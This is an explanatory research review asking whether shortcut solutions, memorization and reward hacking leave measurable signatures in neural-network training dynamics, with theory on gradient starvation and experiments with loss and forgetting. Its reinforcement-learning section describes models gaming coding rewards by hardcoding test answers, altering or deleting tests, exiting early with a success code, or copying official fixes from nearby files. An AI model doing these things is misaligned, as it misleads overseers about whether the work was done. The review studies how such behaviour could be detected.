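# Do Shortcut Solutions Leave Distinctive Signatures in Learning Dynamics?

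## Shortcuts, memorization and generalization, and what can be recorded during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function gives the right outputs on a collection of examples, and usually many different settings achieve this. Some settings implement a general rule that also gives right answers in new situations. Some implement a shortcut, a rule that works on the training examples because of an accident in how people collected them and fails where that accident is absent. Others do little more than store the answers to particular examples. All three kinds can produce a perfect score in training.

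Researchers cannot distinguish these solutions by their final score, so they have begun to study how a network arrives at them. A model's learning dynamics are the changes in its losses, predictions, gradients and internal representations from one training step to the next. A signature of a solution would be a measurable pattern in those changes that occurs with that kind of solution and not with the others. Developers could watch for signatures during training to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

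### The waterbird example

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study shortcuts. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background, so a network can classify 95% of the training pictures correctly from the background alone.

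The bird is the core feature, the property of the input that the intended rule uses, and the background is the spurious feature, which the shortcut uses. Pictures that the shortcut classifies correctly are majority examples, and those it misclassifies, such as a gull in front of a forest, are minority examples. Minority examples are scarce, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

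Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, for 300 passes through these pictures. By the end it classified every training picture correctly, including the minority. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in the training set. Its accuracy on the worst of the four was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

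In another of their runs, stopped after a single pass through the training data, the network got only 7.1% of the training pictures in its worst group right, and 6.7% of the new ones. Further training therefore raised the worst group's accuracy from 7% to 100% on the training pictures but only from 7% to 60% on new ones. Some of what the network learned was about birds and carried over to new pictures, but the remaining forty points of improvement were limited to the training pictures. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes large networks as using the spurious feature for the majority and memorizing the minority.

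### Rules shared by many examples, and answers to one

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort solutions by the tests they pass. An overfitted solution (pure memorization is the clearest case) succeeds on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut succeeds on new examples from the same source but fails on data that differ from them systematically. The intended rule succeeds on those data too. In their toy experiment, a small network learned to distinguish stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the shapes were moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all have worked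 equally well in training, so testing on similar pictures could not have shown which one the network was using.

This way of sorting puts the shortcut closer to the general rule than to memorization, because many examples support it. More than four thousand of the training pictures, showing waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, all push the parameters towards using the background, just as they might have pushed them towards using the bird. The model gets a memorized example right only because that example was in its training data, and nothing else in the data supports the answer.

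If someone removes one picture of a gull over the sea and retrains the network, it will still call that picture a waterbird, because it can learn to associate the sea with waterbirds from all the other seascapes. If they instead remove a memorized picture of a gull in a forest, the network's answer will probably change. A measurement that is sensitive to this difference will identify memorized examples, but it will not distinguish majority examples that the network solves by the shortcut from examples that it solves by a general rule. There is no reason to expect shortcuts and memorization to look alike in training, and we can infer little about whether one is detectable from evidence that the other is.

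Shortcut learning and memorization can occur together. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated data with a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that agrees with it 90% of the time. They scaled up the spurious feature so that the model would learn it first, and it did. Without noise, the minority of examples where the spurious feature disagreed with the label then forced the model to switch to the core feature, and it generalized. When each example also had its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorize the minority examples. The training loss then fell to zero, which left no pressure to learn the core feature.

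Memorization may therefore be an indirect sign of a shortcut. In Waterbirds, too, Bayat and colleagues estimated that including a picture in the training set affects the network's answer on that picture more for minority pictures than for majority ones. But this sign appears on the examples where the shortcut fails, so it can't be found without such examples.

Bayat and colleagues doubt that training reveals much. They argue that the learning algorithm treats all correlations alike, and that only held-out data (data not used in training) can show whether a learned feature generalizes. They are right about what the algorithm rewards, but different solutions may still develop differently during training. In their own simulation, the model learns the spurious feature first, then either the core feature or the noise.

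The boundary between shortcuts and memorization is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) studies spurious patterns that appear in only a handful of training examples, and it uses the term "partial memorization". The terms are also used loosely. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many papers use "memorization" as a synonym for learning or fitting, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) finds that "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" are mostly used informally.

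Networks can also fail to generalize without using a shortcut. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, gave small networks a task with many irrelevant inputs and no spurious cue. All twenty training configurations they tried stayed at chance on the hardest part of the task. They treat fitting the data, using the intended evidence and being independent of a spurious cue as separate properties that each need their own test.

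### What a training run records

The loss measures how far the model's output for an example is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that parameter were increased slightly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that loss, and repeats. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Developers periodically save a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint, which they can use later to measure what they did not measure during training.

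Researchers have proposed four signals that one can compute from such material:

- The loss trajectory is the sequence of loss values that one example, or the whole training set, has over training.
- A forgetting event is a step at which the model begins to misclassify an example that it had classified correctly.
- The variance of gradients, or VoG, scores how much the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input (for a picture, its sensitivity to each pixel) varies across saved checkpoints.
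- The consistency score, or C-score, is the probability that models trained on random subsets of the data without an example classify that example correctly.

The first three need only one training run. The consistency score (C-score) needs many, so it describes the data and the training method more than any particular run. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists both VoG and the C-score among the substitutes that take less compute than measuring memorization directly. Their use as substitutes for measuring memorization is a reason for caution in applying them to shortcuts.

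### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Unlike the bird task, where every picture comes with its correct label, reinforcement learning uses no labels. The model, called the policy, attempts a task, and some procedure gives each complete attempt, or rollout, a number called the reward. Training then changes the parameters to make rollouts with a high reward more probable, where "high" is often relative to other rollouts of the same task.

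Training measures a proxy for the true reward, which is the success the designers wanted. Reward hacking is earning a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, without doing the intended task. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to collect reward at the expense of every other measure of success.

Programming tasks are now the standard examples, because their reward usually comes from running tests on the code. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the *n*th prime number, and the tests check that the fifth is 11 and the tenth is 29. A program that hardcodes those two answers passes, even if it is wrong for every other number. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models that receive reward for misbehaviour, counts such hardcoding as a hack, along with any other way of passing the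 tests without solving the task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, mentions two more: altering or deleting the tests, and ending the program early with a code that signals success.

The policy that wrote the prime-number program has learned a shortcut, by the definitions above. The program itself is a lookup table and could naturally be called memorization, but the policy has learned a more general way to earn reward, which works on any task whose tests it can read. Gui uses the phrase "learned shortcut" for a related habit of coding models, which search nearby files for the official fix when a problem is hard.

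In the bird pictures, relying on the background gives the wrong answer on one training example in twenty, and those errors keep the loss up until the network finds some way to fit them. By contrast, a hack that the tests never catch earns full reward every time, so there are no minority examples where a signal could show up.

Finished models vary widely in how often they do this. The security company Gray Swan measured rates across 25 scenarios from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

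What counts as a hack also depends on what the designers meant and whether they wrote it down. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model was told to show its own ability at chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out using an engine, it used one in none of five attempts. Five attempts are few, but the size of the change suggests that at least part of the apparent cheating resulted from the wording of the instructions. This matters for any proposed signature, because testing a detector of hacks requires first deciding which rollouts are hacks.

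### Where a signature could appear, and what it would have to do

A shortcut might leave a signature in a single example, a feature, or the whole training run. Most of the available measurements are of single examples, with each picture getting a loss curve or a score. But each picture in a dataset like Waterbirds contains both a bird and a background, and the score is one number for both. When Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds and trained on the birds alone, a common error-based measure of difficulty changed markedly for the same bird. An ordinary bird can be rated harder than an unusual one merely because of the background it was pasted onto.

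A shortcut differs from a general rule in which feature the model uses, so features are the natural thing to study, but they are also the hardest to observe. Wei and colleagues hold that memorization and pattern learning both operate on features, and that researchers study examples and whole models instead because a network's features are so hard for people to discern. Fazla and Hashemi got around this by separating bird from background by hand and feeding each to the network every few epochs. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports the same sequence for coloured digits, with colour learned early and shape dominant only later. Both results are direct evidence of a difference in timing, but in both cases the experimenters knew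 beforehand which feature was spurious.

Run-level measurements are meant to predict which kind of solution the training as a whole is heading for. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) reports an encouraging result for memorization. Across 100 runs on five datasets with 40% noisy labels, fourteen measurements from epochs 1 to 15 predicted how much the network would be memorizing from epoch 35 on, with an AUC of 0.96 (the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing). The best single measurement was the slope of the gap between fit to the noisy labels and fit to the true ones, so using it requires some true labels. The runs also involved wrong labels, which a network has to memorize one at a time, rather than a shortcut.

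To be useful against shortcuts, a signature has to distinguish them from other causes of the same learning behavior. A gull in a forest, a blurred gull and a mislabeled gull may all keep a high loss for many epochs, so the loss curve alone is not enough to tell them apart. A rule that the network learns quickly and never forgets may be the shortcut or, on an easy task, the intended rule.

A useful signature also has to appear early, while developers can still repair the reward or return to a clean checkpoint. Once a policy hacks most of its tasks, anyone who reads a few rollouts can see it, and training has already been reinforcing the behavior for some time.

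Finally, a signature has to work without advance knowledge of the shortcut. Several methods try to do this by assuming that networks learn shortcuts first. *Just Train Twice* (2021), one of the best known, relies on that assumption to find the minority examples, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls it a highly nontrivial condition that has lacked theoretical justification. The requirement is severe, but without it there is little point in looking for a signature, because someone who already suspects the background can put half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, as Sagawa and colleagues did with their test pictures, and count the mistakes.

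## Theory: why shortcuts tend to be learned first, and what training data alone cannot reveal

### How one feature gets ahead of another

In a task with two classes, write the label as y = +1 or −1 and the network's output as h, so that the sign of h is the network's guess. The margin m = yh is positive when the guess is right. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and each example pushes the output towards its label with strength 1/(1 + e^m). When the network is undecided, every example has a margin of 0 and pushes with strength 0.5. At a margin of 3, the strength is only about 0.05.

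In a hundred pictures with the proportions of Waterbirds, the bird and background agree in 95 and disagree in 5. At first, each picture pushes the network towards using the bird with a force of 0.5, for a total of 50. For the background, 95 pictures push in favour and 5 push against, for a net total of 45. These totals alone would lead the network to learn the bird first, but it often learns the background first because the same push changes the output more through some features than through others. Theorists call this the strength of a feature, and it can outweigh reliability. A feature's strength depends partly on how much of the variation in the raw input it accounts for. In a set of coloured digits, Li, Gai and Zhang's *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* attributes 25.4% of the variation to colour, the shortcut, and 16.6% to the class of digit.

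Now suppose the network has fitted only the background. Its margin settles at log 19 (about 2.9) on the majority pictures and −2.9 on the minority, where the pushes for and against the background balance. Each majority picture then pushes with strength 0.05 and each minority picture with 0.95. The total push towards the bird has fallen from 50 to 9.5, and half of it comes from the five minority pictures, which the network may be able to memorize instead of learning the bird. The total would be 2 with one minority picture in a hundred, and with none it would shrink towards zero as the margins grew.

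Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation, meaning that the most frequent features in a dataset prevent the network from learning others that are rarer but equally informative. They also calculated learning speeds for a simple case, a small network trained on two classes that each consist of one input repeated many times. The time needed to reach a given accuracy on a class is roughly inversely proportional to the class's share of the data multiplied by the size of its input. If the inputs are equally large, a class with nine tenths of the data reaches that accuracy in about a ninth of the time the other class needs. They thought gradient starvation might help explain why networks generalize so well, since training reaches the simplest explanation first, as Occam's razor would recommend.

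Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a formal definition in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker whenever the same examples carry both, even if the overlap is slight. The proof covers two classes and two features, and it assumes a network so wide that its neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training. This kernel measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another.

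Their demonstration used points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard remedies for overfitting did not get it to use the vertical coordinate again.

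Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the label better. Fazla and Hashemi trace the idea to several papers, including *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by Shah and colleagues (2020). Gradient starvation helps explain why the features learned first can stay dominant.

### The log 2 theorem

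Fazla and Hashemi derived a condition for the shortcut to take the lead. It uses these quantities:

- y_i is the label of example i, either +1 or −1.
- a_i is its spurious attribute, also +1 or −1 (water or land, say).
- α is the share of training examples with a_i = y_i, the majority. It is more than one half.
- β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core feature and the spurious feature.

Their proof makes four assumptions. The network's output before training averages zero over random starting parameters. The output is the sum of two parts with separate parameters, one receiving only the core feature and the other only the spurious feature. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with it in a share α of the examples. Finally, the kernel is fixed, and a training step on example i changes the core part of the output on example j in proportion to β_c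 y_i y_j and the spurious part in proportion to β_s a_i a_j.

At the start, every example pushes towards its own label with an average strength of one half. In the core part, these pushes all point the same way, so the output on example j moves towards the correct label at a rate of β_c/2. In the spurious part, the majority and minority push in opposite directions, and the average of a_i y_i over the data is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. The output therefore also moves towards a_j at a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2. This second movement adds to the first for majority examples and opposes it for minority examples.

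An undecided network has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, on every example. If β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, there is a period at the start of training when the loss is below log 2 for majority examples and above it for minority ones. With β_s = 2 and β_c = 1, the initial rates are:

| Majority share α | β_s(2α − 1) | Core part | Spurious part | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
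| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

At α = 0.95 the condition holds, because 1.8 is greater than 1, and the network at first gets worse on the minority examples. At α = 0.7 the condition fails, the core part grows faster than the shortcut part, and both losses decrease. The threshold is α = 0.75. Even at α = 0.7, where neither loss rises above log 2, the shortcut still affects the loss curves. The minority margin grows only a ninth as fast as the majority margin, so ranking the examples by early loss would still show the minority with the highest losses.

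Since 2α − 1 is at most 1, the condition also requires the spurious feature to be stronger than the core feature, so in this model a shortcut is not learned first just because it is common.

The theorem guarantees that the period exists, but the period may be too short to notice. The theorem also describes the loss at the average margin over many random initializations, whereas a single network starts with random outputs, so its losses scatter. In a second version of the model, Fazla and Hashemi let feature strengths differ between examples. A minority example's loss then rises only if its spurious feature is strong enough relative to its core feature, so the loss on a distinctive gull in front of a faint forest may fall from the first step.

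### Whether the shortcut keeps its lead

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, avoids fixed kernels and separate parameters, which make the mathematics easier but are absent from real networks. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of the inputs, and the remaining numbers are noise. A two-layer network trains on fresh inputs at every step, so it cannot memorize any.

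After a very brief initial phase, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially, while those for XOR stay close to their small starting values. Once the shortcut has produced large margins on the majority, its weights grow more slowly and the gradient towards XOR becomes exponentially small. For large d, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. By then, the network has been trained on about as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut.

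The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, and it covers a limited length of training. When λ stays constant, the core feature can catch up. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. For a single idealized neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are in the minority and 0.09 when 1% are, so the core feature emerges about four times more slowly with the smaller minority. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the leftover push from the hundred pictures above, which was 9.5 per hundred at λ = 0.05.

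These results partly justify methods such as *Just Train Twice*, which use the errors of a briefly trained network to identify minority examples. They also show that this training can be too brief. If a developer stops before the network relies mainly on the shortcut, its errors may have little to do with the minority.

Li, Gai and Zhang conclude from an evolutionary game theory model that whether a network learns the core feature or the shortcut depends on how training samples the data. In the model, each training example is a player with two possible strategies. In the core strategy, its gradient mainly improves a subnetwork for the core feature, and in the shortcut strategy, it mainly improves one for the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in the example's own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff gains players at the next step, apart from rare random switches. The researchers prove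 that all players end up with the shortcut strategy if every step uses the whole dataset, and with the core strategy if training uses small random batches.

This needs stronger assumptions than the XOR result. The two subnetworks must already exist and share no neurons, and the two strategies must push in perpendicular directions with equal force. The result for small batches also requires universal use of the core strategy to yield a higher reward than universal use of the shortcut strategy, which partly assumes the conclusion. In the experiment on coloured digits, accuracy was 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with the full dataset. This difference is small, and the test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images.

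LaBonte and Muthukumar also train with random batches, and their model ends up relying on the shortcut. The two theorems are compatible because the XOR proof requires batches so large that the gradient has little randomness. Together, they cast doubt on whether shortcut learning has one typical course, since the share of minority examples and the batch size may both change it.

### A slower shortcut that speed does not reveal

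Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study learning speed directly in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (neural tangent kernel). A fixed kernel splits into eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs that training fits independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue κ. With squared-error loss, the unfitted part of a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and t is time, so the network learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue in a tenth of the time.

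The eigenvalues can be calculated for a linear network, which has no nonlinear steps between its layers, when the data form round clusters. If the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, larger clusters give larger eigenvalues. The majority examples form the large clusters, so the network learns the shortcut first.

The trained network also keeps relying more on the larger clusters. Suppose the centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1. The network's weight on a cluster's direction is then π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With no variance, both would get 1, so the early lead lasts only because examples in the same cluster differ from each other.

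This calculation limits what gradient starvation can explain. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed penalising large outputs as a remedy, to keep a network from becoming very confident on the majority. Lim and colleagues prove that a linear network under a very strong penalty of this kind weighs its features just as it would under squared-error loss, which also favours the shortcut. Overconfidence on the majority is therefore not the only reason networks favour the shortcut.

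For nonlinear networks, they measured what they call availability, which is how well a given labelling of the data lines up with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues. On coloured digits, the shortcut labels had an availability 0.098 higher than the true labels, with a spread of 0.013 across five runs. On Waterbirds with the standard loss, the difference was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045, which is too noisy to be strong evidence. Before they could measure availability, they had to inspect the network's predictions on test pictures and write down the shortcut it seemed to be using.

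Two of their experiments show how learning speed can mislead. In the first, they shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network Sagawa and colleagues used, from random parameters. It began by calling every picture a landbird, a shortcut that is correct for 78% of the labels. The true labels agree with "always landbird" more often than the background does, so early in training the network's predictions approached the true labels faster than they approached the background. The availability of the background also stayed below that of the true labels. Yet the trained network's predictions on test pictures were closer to the background than to the true labels. Someone who looked for shortcuts only among features learned faster than the intended rule would therefore have missed the background.

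In the other experiment, networks learned to distinguish dogs from cats in a dataset where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. For a network that started from random parameters, colour was the more available feature, and the network came to depend on it. For a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many dogs and cats, the right feature, the animals themselves, was more available, and the network relied mostly on it. Both networks were trained on the same photographs, so which feature is easy depends on what a network has learned before.

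### Two worlds with the same training data

In every theorem above, the researchers decide in advance which feature is the core one. No measurement of training alone can determine this.

In the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, shape and location both predict the label perfectly in training. If the designers want a classifier of shapes, and the shapes will appear anywhere after training, then location is the spurious feature. But the same pictures and labels could be used to train a classifier of locations, where either shape may appear in any corner after training, and then shape would be the spurious feature.

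A training run's record depends only on the training data, the training method and the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. These are either identical in both worlds or have the same distribution, so the record has the same distribution in both. Suppose a detector uses the record to identify either location or shape as the spurious feature, and picks location with probability p. Since p is the same in both worlds, the detector is right with probability p in the first and 1 − p in the second. Its average accuracy across the two worlds is therefore one half, the same as random guessing.

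The argument applies to loss curves, gradients and internal representations. It also applies to scores that require retraining thousands of networks, because those networks learn from parts of the same data. Only an added assumption or data from outside the training set can distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution.

The log 2 theorem gives a small example of this. If α = 1, the spurious feature agrees with every label, so there is no minority, and every margin initially grows at a rate of (β_c + β_s)/2, which stays the same if the two strengths are swapped.

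Minority examples do not remove the problem. Suppose that the designers of Waterbirds want to classify birds in one world and backgrounds in another, where their annotators looked at the bird instead and so mislabeled 5% of the pictures. A gull in a forest with the label "water" is a minority example in the first world and a labeling error in the second, but the files are the same in both, so its loss curve is too. Fazla and Hashemi exclude the second world by assuming that the core feature always agrees with the label. That assumption is often reasonable, but it relies on knowledge about the annotators that nobody can get from the curves.

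Pezeshki and colleagues touch on the same point in discussing gradient starvation. If the dominant feature also holds in the test data, starvation is useful because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that might lead to overfitting. Whether a training run succeeded therefore depends on data it never used. Bayat and colleagues were right that one needs held-out data to know whether a feature generalizes, and those data have to include cases where the candidate features lead to different predictions.

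The argument does not rule out using the record to find out which features a network uses. Two networks trained on the same pictures may come to use different features, perhaps because of their batch sizes or starting parameters, and their records may well differ. A developer may be able to tell from the record that a network is using location, but cannot tell from it that using location is a mistake.

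The argument does not apply to memorization, which is defined without reference to the test data. The test for memorization, removing a picture and retraining, requires only the training data and the training method, so its result is the same in both worlds. Holding out part of the original data also shows whether a network generalizes to new examples from the same source. The original data is therefore enough to determine whether a network is memorizing or generalizing in this ordinary sense, but not whether it has learned a shortcut.

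### Speed as evidence

Arguably, the two worlds are not equally likely. People rarely want a network to classify corners, and the features that have caused trouble in practice, such as colours and backgrounds, tend to be simpler than the intended ones. If shortcuts are usually the simpler feature, a feature that the network learns unusually fast should be suspected of being a shortcut, although speed alone doesn't prove that it is one.

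This reply is fair, and it explains how methods like *Just Train Twice* can work. But the argument still holds, because the link between simplicity and spuriousness comes from experience with other tasks. Measures of difficulty such as prediction depth (the layer from which a network's layer-by-layer guesses for an input no longer change) can be used to identify shortcuts only by relying on the same link.

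It is unclear how strong the link is. In many of the standard datasets, researchers planted the shortcuts themselves and chose easy ones, such as a colour, a background or a patch in the corner. Those datasets can show that networks learn easy shortcuts early, but not how often shortcuts in ordinary data are easy. The small birds and the pretrained network of Lim and colleagues are both counterexamples, since the shortcut seemed slow to learn in the first case and the intended feature was easy to learn in the second.

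Base rates are also a problem. Every network learns some feature first, whether or not its data contain a shortcut. Suppose that one dataset in ten contains a shortcut and that the network always learns it first. A developer who always flagged the first feature would catch every shortcut, but nine out of ten flags would be wrong. To do better, the developer needs some other reason to doubt the feature. In the stars and moons example, one picture of a star in a corner associated with moons would be enough, provided that someone who knows the classifier's purpose has labelled it.

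## Tracking single examples through one training run: loss, forgetting and gradients

To test a measurement of memorization, researchers need to know which examples a network has memorized, so they usually introduce wrong labels. They take a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct, replace some of them at random, and train a network until it fits every example. If one picture of a truck is now labelled "frog" and the network answers "frog", it must have memorized that example. Most of these experiments use MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

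### Real labels first, random labels later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data, on real pictures with random labels, and on random pixels. In one experiment they trained a simple network for a single epoch, repeated this 100 times with different starting parameters and data orderings, and recorded how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data it got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. On random pixels, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. The results for real pictures with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network still made some use of patterns the pictures shared.

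Arpit and colleagues also replaced between 20% and 80% of the real labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then declined as it fitted the wrong labels. During the decline, the network's decisions became more intricate. The researchers measured this by the share of pictures whose predicted class they could change by altering the pixels imperceptibly, and that share rose sharply once the network began to fit the wrong labels.

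The delay can be long. In the CIFAR-10 runs of *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026), the network at epoch 50 still gave 71–79% of the mislabeled pictures their original, correct label, and gave only 7–11% the wrong label they had been assigned. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a truck labeled "frog" shares its dataset with about 4,000 correctly labeled trucks, which train the network to answer "truck". The loss on the mislabeled truck is high because the network has learned the right answer. At epoch 50, a topological measure of the network's internal representations was also 1.29 to 1.37 times higher for mislabeled pictures than for the others, although no difference was detectable at epoch 10.

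These results support the general claim that networks fit patterns shared by many examples before they fit what is peculiar to one. They provide little evidence about shortcuts, because many examples share those too.

The experiments were also simpler than ordinary training. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that Arpit and colleagues, like others who studied random labels, trained without data augmentation, the routine practice of cropping, flipping or otherwise altering images during training. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, slows the fitting of random labels with little harm to performance on real data. The gap between learning and memorizing therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

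*Memorization in image classification* (2026) trained several networks to fit the same random labels. Their predictions matched on the training images but differed substantially on new ones.

### Forgetting events

The order of learning is only part of an example's history, since a network can forget an example and relearn it. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often this happens in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*. If each check of an example is recorded as 1 when the network classifies it correctly and 0 when it does not, a forgetting event is a 1 followed directly by a 0, and a learning event is a 0 followed directly by a 1. The sequence 0 1 1 0 1 1 contains one forgetting event, between the third and fourth checks, and two learning events.

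Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again, as in 0 0 1 1 1 1. An example the network never learns, as in 0 0 0 0 0 0, has no forgetting events, but they rank it as if the network had forgotten it infinitely often. To save computation, they checked each example only when it appeared in a training batch, so their counts are lower bounds.

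They trained five networks on each of three datasets and counted the examples that were unforgettable in all five runs. These made up 91.7% of MNIST, 75.3% of permuted MNIST (the same digits with their pixels rearranged in one fixed way) and 31.3% of CIFAR-10. The number of times each example was forgotten was fairly reproducible, with an average correlation of 89.2% between pairs of CIFAR-10 runs with different random seeds. To see how much forgetting would happen by chance, they updated a network with shuffled versions of the real gradients. It forgot each example at most twice, and most of them less than once on average.

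In an experiment with 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, the examples that the network forgot most often were mislabeled, and every example it never forgot had its original label. The network forgot the mislabeled pictures far less often when they had their original labels.

Most forgotten examples are hard, not mislabelled. Fewer than one in 200 of CIFAR-10's original labels are wrong, yet 68.7% of the examples were either forgotten or never learned in at least one of the five runs. Forgotten examples are also useful for training. Toneva and colleagues could remove the 30% of CIFAR-10 with the fewest forgetting events and retrain without losing accuracy, whereas removing the same number of examples at random quickly reduced it.

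Later evidence casts doubt on using the number of forgetting events to detect wrong labels. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) changed 10% of the labels in several datasets and tested how well different measurements ranked the mislabeled examples above the others. The number of forgetting events had an AUC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.38 on MNIST. The MNIST value is below 0.5, which means the network tended to forget mislabeled examples less often than correctly labeled ones.

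Maini and colleagues suspect that this happens because the network learns many mislabeled examples very late. An example with the sequence 0 0 0 0 0 1 has no forgetting events, because the network classified it correctly only at the end. The length of training may explain why the two studies disagree, since a network has little time to forget examples it memorizes shortly before training stops. Toneva and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, while Maini and colleagues stopped after at most 100, or as soon as the network had classified every training example correctly for five epochs.

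### Second-split forgetting

Maini and colleagues proposed a different way to use forgetting. They divide the training data into two halves and proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the first half until it classifies every example there correctly, including the mislabeled ones.
2. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
3. After each epoch of this second stage, check the network's answers on the first half.
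4. Record for each example the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again. This is its second-split forgetting time.

"Correctly" here means matching the given label, even if that label is wrong. Mislabeled examples have short forgetting times because the second half contains many examples that contradict them. This can be stated precisely for a linear model with two classes, the case that Maini and colleagues analyse. Let x_i be an example from the first half with label y_i = ±1. Training on the second half adds c_j y_j x_j to the weights for each example j in that half, where every c_j is positive. The margin of x_i therefore changes by the sum over j of c_j y_i y_j (x_i · x_j).

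If example i is a truck labeled "frog", then x_i · x_j is large for every truck j in the second half, and the labels are opposite. Each of these terms is therefore negative, and the network soon goes back to classifying the picture as a truck. If example i is instead a correctly labeled but very unusual truck, and nothing in the second half resembles it, then x_i · x_j is close to zero for every j and the margin only drifts at random. The network forgets this example too if the second stage continues indefinitely, but much later. The proof assumes that different groups of examples point in perpendicular directions and that the second half contains no rare or mislabeled examples.

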